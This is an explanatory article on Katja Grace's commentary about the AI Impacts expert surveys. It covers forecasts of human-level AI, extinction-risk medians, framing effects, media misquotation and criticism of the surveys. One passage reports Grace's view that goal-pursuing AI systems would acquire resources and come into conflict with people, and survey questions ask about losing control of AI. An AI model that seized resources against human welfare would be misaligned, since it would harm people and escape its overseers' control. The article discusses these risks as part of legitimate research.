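# Katja Grace's public commentary on the Expert Surveys on Progress in AI

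## What the surveys ask and Grace's part in them

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of researchers who publish on artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when machines will match human workers, how fast AI will advance, and how good or bad the results could be for humanity. Much of the argument about the survey concerns the median respondent's estimate of the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, which was 5% or more in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

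Katja Grace leads AI Impacts and has led all four rounds of the survey. TIME (2024) described Grace in a September profile as the leader of the organization's research team. People who opened the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) read on its first page that Grace would control their data. Grace therefore comments on the survey as its designer. Few people know better what respondents saw, but Grace also has a stake in the survey looking sound. AI Impacts publishes the anonymized answers and all the questions, so outsiders can check at least some of the commentary.

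Most of Grace's commentary on the surveys is in three written pieces. Grace (2022) summarized the 2022 round in a blog post on 4 August of that year. On 4 January 2024 Grace picked out six results of the 2023 round in a post for AI Impacts, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors: six parts in pictures*. The longest is AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, which Grace published on 31 October 2025 in reply to critics. Grace also discussed the 2023 round on podcasts, including the Cognitive Revolution, Eye4AI and the Future of Life Institute's podcast (*Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*).

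### The four rounds

AI Impacts finds its respondents in the author lists of leading AI conferences and, since 2023, one journal. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it collected the names of people who had published at six venues in the previous year and found email addresses for 20,066 (92%). After a pilot that compared paid with unpaid invitations, it offered everyone $50 for taking part.

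| Round | Venues invited | Respondents | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two: NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | May 2017 (preprint), 2018 (journal) |
| 2022 | Two: NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | August 2022 |
| 2023 | Six: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR | 2,778 | January 2024 (preprint), October 2025 (journal) |
| 2024 | Top AI venues | 1,580 | Between 31 October 2025 and August 2026 |

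*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results as a preprint, and the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds together. AI Impacts published the 2024 results on a separate page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time, but by its own count the 2023 round had nearly 1,200 more respondents.

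AI Impacts has kept most of the questions the same from round to round so that it can compare answers across years. The team has added some questions and edited a few that had become outdated. It tries out questions on test respondents, who say aloud what they think each one means. The pool of invited authors changed in 2023, but 58% of that year's respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that this subset's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

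### When machines will match people

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people can and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. It also tells them to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts as automatable once a machine could do it, even if every employer continues to use human workers.

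These definitions describe nearly the same state of the world. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Yet in 2016, 2022 and 2023 the forecasts for FAOL were more than sixty years later than those for HLMI. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why, but they point to differences in how the two questions are introduced. Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People in the FAOL group, unlike those in the HLMI group, first estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, and then think of an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. Considering specific occupations first may affect their answers about all occupations.

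The surveys also split respondents by how they give their dates. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, a respondent says how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. Under the fixed-years framing, a respondent gives the chance that HLMI exists in 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person keeps one framing for the whole survey, to limit confusion. The fixed-years framing produced later forecasts in all three of those rounds. This is a framing effect, in which the wording changes the answer although the subject stays the same.

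### How badly it might turn out

AI Impacts asks all respondents the same main question about consequences. It tells them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and asks how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". Respondents answer by dividing 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

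The probability is conditional on HLMI, so a researcher who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can still give a high figure. Extinction is only an example, so a respondent could also count a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

AI Impacts later added questions that pin the catastrophe down more tightly. All of them concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and they differ in the cause or the time limit:

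- Since 2022: the chance that "future AI advances" cause it.
- Since 2022: the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it.
- Since 2023: the chance that "future AI advances" cause it "within the next 100 years".

Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that the team included disempowerment because it cares about scenarios that effectively end humanity, not just those in which everyone dies. Readers therefore can't treat the answers as estimates of the chance of literal extinction, which Grace lists among the survey's limitations.

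Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI could ruin humanity, and the next hundred years are only part of the future, so a coherent answer can't put either of these narrower risks above the general one. Grace relies on this rule in the FAQ. If a random group of researchers puts the risk within a century at 5% or more, then researchers in general presumably put the risk for all time at 5% or more too. This inference assumes that the groups are alike and that people answer coherently. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, but it doesn't make the answers coherent.

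### Who sees which question

In the 2023 survey, 2,778 people answered at least one question, but only 655 answered the extinction question with the hundred-year limit. Most of the others never saw that version, because the survey software randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings. Another 1,321 people answered the general wording, and 661 answered the wording about control. In total, 2,637 people answered one of the three, or 95% of everyone who took part.

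According to the AI Impacts FAQ, most of the survey's questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Each respondent estimated dates for only four of 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, which left around 250 estimates per task. A low count therefore mostly reflects how many people the software assigned to the question. It makes the estimate noisier but doesn't by itself make it biased.

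Splitting people up like this keeps the survey short, at around 15 minutes by the 2022 estimate, and lets the team test wordings against each other. Versions are assigned at random, so if two groups answer very differently, the cause is almost certainly the question rather than the people. But HLMI and FAOL go to different people, so the sixty-year gap is between two groups, and nobody can tell from the survey whether a single researcher asked both questions would have given such contradictory dates.

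Random assignment also doesn't explain every missing answer in 2022. That year 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023, and 559 answered the five-outcome question, which was meant for everyone. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of those who saw a question answered it, so these missing answers seem to come mainly from people leaving early. The completion figures Grace gives in the FAQ are for 2023 and don't apply to the 2022 survey.

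### Medians and aggregate forecasts

Grace usually reports the risk answers as medians, meaning the middle answer when they are put in order. If three researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 1%, 5% and 40%, the median is 5% and the mean (the ordinary average) is about 15%. If the highest answer rises from 40% to 90%, the mean rises to 32% but the median stays at 5%. A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents said 5% or more, but it doesn't show whether they agreed on 5% or how high the upper half goes.

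Combining the date forecasts takes more steps, because each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts first fits a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves often used for waiting times, to each person's three pairs. The fitted curve rises from 0% towards 100% and gives that person's implied probability for every year, including years the survey didn't ask about. The team then averages everyone's curves year by year. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that HLMI exists within t years, and there are n people, the aggregate forecast is F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n. The headline date is the year in which F reaches 50%.

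An example with three invented respondents shows how this works. To keep the arithmetic easy, each has the simplest kind of gamma curve, in which the chance that HLMI has not yet arrived halves at regular intervals. The interval is 10 years for Ana, 20 for Ben and 100 for Carla.

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 7% | 29% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 13% | 46% |
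| 23 | 80% | 55% | 15% | 50% |
| 40 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 64% |

The aggregate forecast is 23 years, a little later than the median of the three personal dates (Ben's 20) and much earlier than their mean of 43. Extreme answers affect the aggregate only slightly. If Carla were much more skeptical, with an interval of 1,000 years, the mean would rise to 343 years but the aggregate only to 28.

Averaging is not the only defensible way to combine the curves. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data and was "quite uncertain" whether a mean or a median of the individual curves suits the purpose better. He also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single estimate, arguing that two separate headline dates let people quote whichever one they like. The band that AI Impacts draws around its aggregate was narrower in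 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this is because more people answered, not because the researchers had come closer to agreeing.

### The 2016 round

The first round already had most of these features. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 researchers. The aggregate forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061, which was 45 years away, and of FAOL by 2136. On the long-run impact of HLMI, the median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. (These add up to 80% because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person.) The survey did not yet include the more specific extinction questions, so the 5% comes from a single question that mentioned extinction only as an example. Grace recalls that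 the paper was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017. When the survey was repeated in 2022, she compared the new answers with both the 2061 forecast and the 5%.

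## August 2022: the first summary and its puzzles

AI Impacts closed the 2022 survey on 3 August, and Grace published a summary the next day, titled *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* Grace (2022) called it a preliminary report, and it contained a few short paragraphs of results and almost nothing on method. Grace wrote that the cover picture was "probably" a confidence interval, but that everyone who could be sure "went to bed a while ago".

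### A forecast that moved by two years

The first result was an even chance of HLMI by 2059, 37 years after the survey. In 2016 the wait had been 45 years, so Grace wrote that the timeline had become about eight years shorter in six years. That is correct but easy to misread, because six of the eight years had simply passed:

- 2016 + 45 years = 2061
- 2022 + 37 years = 2059

If researchers hadn't changed their minds at all, the wait would still have fallen, to 39 years. The date itself moved by only two.

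Two years is the better measure of how far opinion moved, but Gwern, a commenter under the copy of Grace's post on the forum LessWrong, argued that eight was more striking. That figure relies on the so-called Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people always predict human-level AI for some safe time after their own retirement, so the predicted date should recede over time. By that rule, the 2022 forecast should have been 2067, eight years later than it was. Gwern doesn't believe the law and raised it mainly to annoy people who do. Another commenter checked the data and found almost no relation between how long respondents had worked in the field and when they expected HLMI. Without the law, there is no reason to expect the date to recede.

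Grace also warned that 2059 is on the early side. That figure leaves out the answers about full automation of labor, which had produced much later dates in 2016.

### Twenty-nine years or forty-six

The two-year change looks even smaller beside the framing effect. The aggregate forecast was 29 years, or 2051, among people asked for a number of years (the fixed-probabilities framing), and 46 years, or 2068, among people asked for probabilities (the fixed-years framing).

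Two hypothetical answers from 2022 show how such a gap can arise even when each answer sounds moderate. One researcher, asked how long until HLMI has a 50% chance of existing, says 30 years, which is 2052. Another, asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, says 45%, which puts the 50% point after 2062.

The published figure of 37 years combines the two groups' answers. The first group's average curve reaches 50% at 29 years, when the second group's is still lower. The second group's curve reaches 50% at 46 years, when the first group's is already higher. The combined curve therefore crosses 50% between those points, almost exactly halfway. The headline date would have been about 2051 if AI Impacts had asked everyone for years, and about 2068 if it had asked everyone for probabilities.

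That is a difference of 17 years from wording alone, more than eight times the two-year shift since 2016. Both rounds mixed the two framings, which makes comparing them fairer, but the shift is still weak evidence that researchers had changed their minds. Grace reported the gap without explaining it or choosing between the framings. She also noted that individuals differed so much that almost any combination of date and probability had some respondent who roughly endorsed it.

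### The 5% median

The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad, the same as in 2016. Grace mentioned that a survey by Zhang and colleagues had found 2% on a similar question. AI Impacts cautions that Zhang's team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of the data isn't directly comparable.

The spread of answers is more informative than the 5% median. In Grace's summary, 48% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more and 25% put it at zero. Only about 27% fell in between, so the 5% is not a consensus. The median would also have doubled if about a dozen more of the 559 respondents had answered 10% or higher.

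Some readers on LessWrong objected to the zeros, because someone who assigns a probability of exactly zero is claiming certainty. Others thought respondents had rounded down, which seems likely when the task is to divide 100% among five boxes. The median would still be 5% if every zero were really 0.5%.

### Why losing control came out as likelier than extinction

Grace wrote that the badness of an "extremely bad" outcome "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so she added the first two extinction questions. The median answer was 5% for extinction caused by future AI advances in general, and 10% for extinction caused by human inability to control AI.

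Grace called this weird. A narrower risk can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. She attributed this to different people having answered the two questions, and to the median being "quite near the divide between 5% and 10%". People tend to give round numbers, so a median near that divide can move straight from 5% to 10%.

Two invented groups of nine researchers show the effect:

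| Group | Answers, in order | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 0, 0, 1, 5, **5**, 10, 10, 20, 50 | 5% | 11.2% |
| Loss of control | 0, 0, 1, 5, **10**, 10, 10, 20, 50 | 10% | 11.8% |

The groups differ by only one answer, which doubles the median but hardly changes the mean. Nobody here has contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both questions, and everyone in the second group might have given at least as high a figure for AI in general.

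The real groups were small enough for this to happen. According to Sundin's May 2023 fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, 149 people answered the general question and 162 answered the one about control. If 48% of all researchers would say 10% or more to either question, a random group of that size would have a median of about 10% roughly three times in ten, and the two groups would differ in the observed direction about one time in five. So chance is enough to explain the 2022 result.

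AI Impacts' results page, which Grace co-wrote, suggests the representativeness heuristic as another possible explanation: people often judge a specific, easily pictured story to be more likely than the broader event that includes it. Unlike "future AI advances", the phrase "human inability to control" AI offers such a story. A LessWrong commenter made a related guess, that few people working on AI had considered that very smart systems might be hard to control until they read the question.

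The next survey somewhat supports these explanations. In 2023, with at least four times as many answers to each question, the medians that AI Impacts lists were again 5% for AI in general and 10% for loss of control, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. The wording about control probably pushes answers up a little, and the clustering at 5% and 10% makes that small increase look like a doubling.

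Grace cared less about the mismatch than about the size of both numbers. The medians didn't drop when the question named extinction or permanent disempowerment, as they should have if "extremely bad" had mostly meant ordinary disasters. Grace concluded that respondents to the older question had not just been "catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes". The inference is reasonable, especially since the new questions didn't tell people to assume that HLMI will exist, which should have lowered their answers if anything. But the new questions included disempowerment, so the result can't show that respondents had literal extinction in mind.

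### The whole spread of answers

Grace returned to the same data on 8 March 2023. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) charts how each respondent divided 100% probability among the possible outcomes, with respondents ordered by the probability they gave the worst one. Comparison with the 2016 answers shows that opinion had shifted a good deal, although the median stayed at 5%.

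| Outcome of HLMI | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Mean 2016 | Mean 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 27% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 20% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 9% | 14% |

Grace was most struck by the change at the pessimistic end, in what the post calls the "big black bar of doom". The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance had risen from 3% to 9%. Those 9% alone account for at least 4.5 points of the 14% mean, but the median would be the same if they had all said 6%. Sundin counted more people at the optimistic end, with 110 (20%) giving an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, compared with 50 for an extremely bad outcome.

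Grace added the two bad categories together and wrote that researchers put 31% of their credence on AI "making the world markedly worse". "Markedly" is stronger than the questionnaire's wording for the milder category, "on balance bad". She was more careful about the 5% median for an extremely bad outcome. She explained that it did not mean 5% of researchers expected such an outcome, which would be much less alarming, and that nearly half of them gave it a probability of 10% or more.

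Support for safety research also rose. In 2022, 69% of respondents thought society should prioritize it more or much more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. In AI Impacts' breakdown, the whole increase was in "much more", which went from 14% to 33%, while "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%. The questionnaire's examples of safety research included making models easier to interpret and policy research on how to maximize AI's public benefits, so someone unworried about extinction could easily want more of it.

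Part of that rise may also come from new respondents rather than people changing their minds. A member of the survey team commented on Grace's LessWrong post that, among the 2016 participants the team had recontacted, 59% wanted more or much more, about halfway between the two headline figures. The team hadn't yet looked up what those people had said in 2016, so this is only a hint.

Views on very fast AI progress had hardly changed since 2016. AI Impacts asked about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. The median respondent again gave it an "about even chance" of being broadly right. The median estimate of the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of HLMI rose from 50% to 60%.

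### "Half of AI researchers"

By spring 2023 the extinction result was circulating in a form Grace hadn't used. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made it a main argument of a popular talk. BroBible quoted him as saying that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance "that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI", but left the 10% out of its headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*.

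The claim appeared in the New York Times on 24 March, in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding an airplane after half its engineers had given it a 10% chance of crashing. They wrote that half of the "over 700 top academics and researchers" surveyed about AI risk saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems. A month later in TIME, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, shortened the claim to half of AI researchers giving AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

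The survey had three results that such a sentence could rest on:

| Question | People answering | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | Less than half |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 50% |

Harris's version is the closest to an actual survey question. By Sundin's count, exactly half of the people who answered the question about control (81 of 162) gave 10% or more. That count would normally put the median slightly under 10%, so either the count or the published median may be slightly off. But Harris left out disempowerment and spoke of AI researchers in general, when only 17% of the researchers contacted had responded.

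The Times essay mentioned disempowerment but left out the part about control. It therefore described the general question, where fewer than half of respondents gave 10%. It also put the figure 700 next to a result from 162 people. Sundin accuses Harari of claiming that over 700 academics had answered the question. The essay doesn't quite state that, though most readers would read it that way. Tegmark's sentence mentions neither loss of control nor disempowerment, and no question in the survey supports it as written.

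The inaccuracies affect what the number describes more than the number itself. "Nearly half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome" is true, rests on 559 answers and is almost as alarming as the inaccurate version. The site for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* later used roughly this wording. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* gives the 48% and quotes the words "extremely bad", although it calls the respondents conference attendees, when they were authors, and gives their number as 738.

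Grace doesn't seem to have publicly corrected any of these writers. The *Media* page on Grace's website lists the Times essay among press uses of the 2022 survey without comment. Grace came closest to a correction in October 2025, writing in AI Impacts' FAQ that simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead if many participants had other catastrophes in mind. Grace also conceded there that the 2022 post had been "terse", and that thin description of the method may have helped misunderstandings spread.

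## January 2024: the larger survey and the press

AI Impacts ran its next survey in October 2023, fourteen months after the 2022 round. In between, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two widely signed open letters had brought AI risk into the news. Grace presented the results on 4 January 2024 in a short post for AI Impacts, alongside the preprint. She made six points:

1. The expected wait for human-level AI had fallen by one to five decades. The even-odds date moved from 2060 to 2047 for HLMI and from 2164 to 2116 for FAOL. (The 2022 figure for HLMI had been 2059 before small corrections to the code and data.)
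2. Most narrower milestones had also moved closer. Respondents expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers about 25 years earlier than the 2022 group had, and to write a New York Times bestseller by about 2030.
3. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similar, and a third to a half gave 10% or more.
4. Each of eleven worrying scenarios struck roughly a third of respondents or more as deserving substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came top with 86%.
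5. Hope and concern usually went together. Good outcomes from HLMI seemed likelier than bad ones to 68% of respondents, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least 5%.
6. Research on minimizing AI's risks deserved higher priority according to 70%. A third wanted "much more", over twice the share in 2016.

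The change in the HLMI date is much firmer evidence of a change of mind than the shift between 2016 and 2022, which was only one year on the corrected figures. The forecast wait fell by 12 years under both framings, from 29 years to 17 among people asked for a number of years and from 46 to 34 among people asked for probabilities. Only about one year of that fall was due to time passing between the surveys.

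Grace's second point is weaker than it sounds. Grace and colleagues compared 32 tasks across the two surveys and found that forecasts had moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average change of one year. In the journal version, they add that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later since 2016. Researchers in 2023 expected machines to master the full set of tasks sooner than researchers in 2016 had, but to master many individual tasks later.

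### The risk answers

Grace stressed that the third point held across four questions:

| Question in 2023 | People answering | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

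Grace told New Scientist that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was "much more telling than the exact percentage risk", a remark quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). The table supports her view, since the means range from 9% to 19% but every median is at least 5%. In IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), a reporter asked whether 5% was good or bad news, and Grace said it was "totally bad news".

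The six points leave out one change in the less alarming direction. Grace and colleagues report in the preprint that the mean on the extremely bad outcome question had fallen from 14% to 9% since 2022, and the share of respondents giving 10% or more had fallen from 48% to 38%. But the two extinction questions that were also in the 2022 survey show no similar fall. The mean for AI advances rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for loss of control fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. It's hard to tell from these results whether researchers had become less worried.

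Grace's fifth point is true of many respondents, but she overstated it when she introduced it by saying that there were "few confident optimists or pessimists". If 68% of respondents were net optimists, meaning they expected more good than bad, and 48% of those gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, then the other 52%, or about 35% of all respondents, gave it less than 5%.

The same arithmetic shows that most of the respondents behind the alarming headline expected AI to turn out well on balance, which Grace could have emphasized more. Of the whole sample, 58% gave disaster at least a 5% chance, and about 33% were net optimists who did so. Grace and the host discussed this mixture of hope and concern on the Future of Life Institute podcast in March 2024, in a separate chapter from the one on the extinction estimates, which lasted about seven minutes.

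### 2047 or 2116

The survey's sharpest contradiction is between its two dates for human-level AI. Machines would master every task in 2047 but would not master every job until 69 years later.

The gap exists even in the raw answers listed in Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts, before any curve-fitting. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median answer of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

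Grace notes in her post that the two questions got very different answers "as always" but doesn't try to explain why. Besides the differences in how the questions are introduced, she and her colleagues offer two guesses in the preprint, based on test interviews. Respondents may picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. They may also take full automation to mean that employers have switched to machines, although they were asked to ignore adoption. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues dropped both guesses and suggested instead that people may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the survey team does, though they still write that they do not know the cause.

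The adoption explanation looks the most promising of these, because workplaces can lag far behind what is technically possible. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues undisrupted, but this seems too weak to explain the gap, because FAOL respondents would have to expect disruptions that set science back by most of a century. AI Impacts could easily test the instruction's effect by giving it to half of the next FAOL group.

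The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wrote that the contrast "makes no sense" and that readers should mostly take 2047 as the researchers' real view. He finds 2047 reasonable and 2116 absurd, but that is an argument about AI, not evidence of what researchers believe. Another survey question gives the earlier date a little independent support. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what share of the way to human-level performance their own fields had covered during their careers. Extrapolating from those answers gives a median of 19 years, close to the 24-year forecast for HLMI and far from the 93-year forecast for FAOL. This doesn't settle the matter, because one field should reach human-level performance before all of them do. Joshua Blake, commenting on a copy of Grace's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised people to quote neither date alone and to give ranges instead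 of medians.

Adamczewski's reanalysis, published in December 2024, combined the two dates into one. He gave the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight, took the median of the individual curves instead of the mean, and replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass exactly through each person's three answers. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The new curves made little difference, so the later midpoint comes mainly from including FAOL. Adamczewski had found that, of seven articles that cited the preprint and gave either date, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Pooling keeps readers from choosing between the dates, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups who disagreed, and it doesn't show which question researchers had understood as intended.

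### Why "a 5% chance" is the wrong summary

Many news stories led with Grace's third point and dropped the "at least". Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is typical. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat. Both make the median sound like an estimate researchers share. On the extremely bad outcome question, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, only about a fifth gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more.

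The 5% is the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, so it is just as wrong to say that 5% of researchers are worried, a misreading Grace had already warned about in 2023. The share who are worried depends on the threshold used. 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 38% gave it at least 10%, and about 10% gave it at least 25%.

Other mistakes changed the numbers themselves, and several made the result look milder:

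- IT Brew called 5% the "average estimate" for AI advances causing extinction. The mean for that question was 16%.
- Gizmodo attached the 5% to AI becoming uncontrollable, but the median for the question about control was 10%.
- The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That was the share among net optimists, and for all participants it was 58%.

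In its September profile of Grace, TIME reported the 5% figure correctly but wrote that researchers "all agree" on prioritizing safety research, when 70% did. It also reported that the date for a 10% chance of HLMI had moved up by a decade, when it had moved up by two years, from 2029 to 2027.

Mowshowitz suggested reporting a median of 5% to 10% and a mean of 9% to 19%, depending on the question. This is accurate but clumsy for a headline. A headline could have said "Most AI researchers surveyed see at least a 5% chance", and the Washington Examiner came close with "5% or greater".

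### Questions that assume the danger

Scientific American gathered the main objections in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* and put some of them to Grace. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions, objecting that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

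Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that there should be "at least one survey" about it. That defends the topic but doesn't address the assumption of HLMI. A better answer is that the three extinction questions don't tell people to assume HLMI, and their medians were the same or higher, so the headline result doesn't depend on the assumption. Respondents could also enter zero, so it isn't true that almost any answer would have been alarming.

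Dietterich worries more broadly that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea. Grace wrote in the 2025 FAQ for AI Impacts that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction, even as an example. Comparing their risk estimates with the other half's would show whether the order matters, but the FAQ doesn't include that comparison.

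Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and was unclear about what the AI could do and when. His objection is partly wrong, because the survey defines HLMI, one extinction question has a hundred-year limit, and another specifies loss of control. But the phrase "future AI advances" is vague enough that a respondent could have almost anything in mind.

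Grace told IT Brew that AI systems with their own goals would acquire resources to pursue them, and that goals which don't put human welfare first would eventually conflict with people. The survey doesn't show how many respondents had this scenario in mind. Adding it to the question might not lower the estimates, since the version that mentioned loss of control got the highest ones.

Van Erven also called such talk a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. Grace answered that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". Her survey fits that answer fairly well, because it also covers bias, inequality and authoritarian control, and respondents were more concerned about deepfakes than about any scenario involving powerful AI with the wrong goals.

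### Funders and Grace's own views

Scientific American also reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Some researchers suspected that this funding had influenced the survey's questions. Grace said the criticism was "probably hard to head off". She added that she didn't know all her colleagues' beliefs about existential risk, and that views at AI Impacts were "more all over the place than people think".

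As evidence of her own balance, Grace pointed to an essay she had written on the other side of the argument, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). In it she set out what she took to be the standard argument for extinction risk: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad for people, and the systems will be able to outcompete humans. She then listed sixteen weaknesses, arguing among other things that "goal-directedness" is a vague idea and that an AI system's goals needn't be fundamentally opposed to human values. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied that existing work already answers these points or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Grace's essay is good evidence that she takes skeptics seriously, but it can't show whether the questionnaire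 is neutral.

Grace gave a fuller answer about funders in the FAQ. She wrote that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders. She added that much of the money goes to respondents, to reduce bias in who takes part, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on that and then introduce bias for a funder's sake.

This is a good answer to the charge of deliberate slanting, and the public data and questions make slanting harder. But it doesn't address a milder objection, that funders who worry about extinction will readily pay for surveys about it even if nobody distorts anything. If that is why money has been easy to find, Grace's first point supports the claim that funding influences the choice of topic, but not the claim that it influences the answers.

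### The worth of guesses

Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis" and wanted funding for research that would assess each risk and benefit. The philosopher Émile Torres told New Scientist, in a passage OODA Loop excerpted, that expert surveys about AI have a poor forecasting record.

Grace gives two reasons in her FAQ to ask anyway. One is that people had often claimed nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, which would be reassuring if true. The survey shows that this claim is false, even if the researchers' guesses are inaccurate. In the TIME profile, Grace made the same case against judging the field by its "loudest five" researchers on Twitter.

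The other reason is that policy always relies on guesses about the future. Grace argued that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. This is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. Skill at forecasting may matter more than knowledge of AI. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues, who asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

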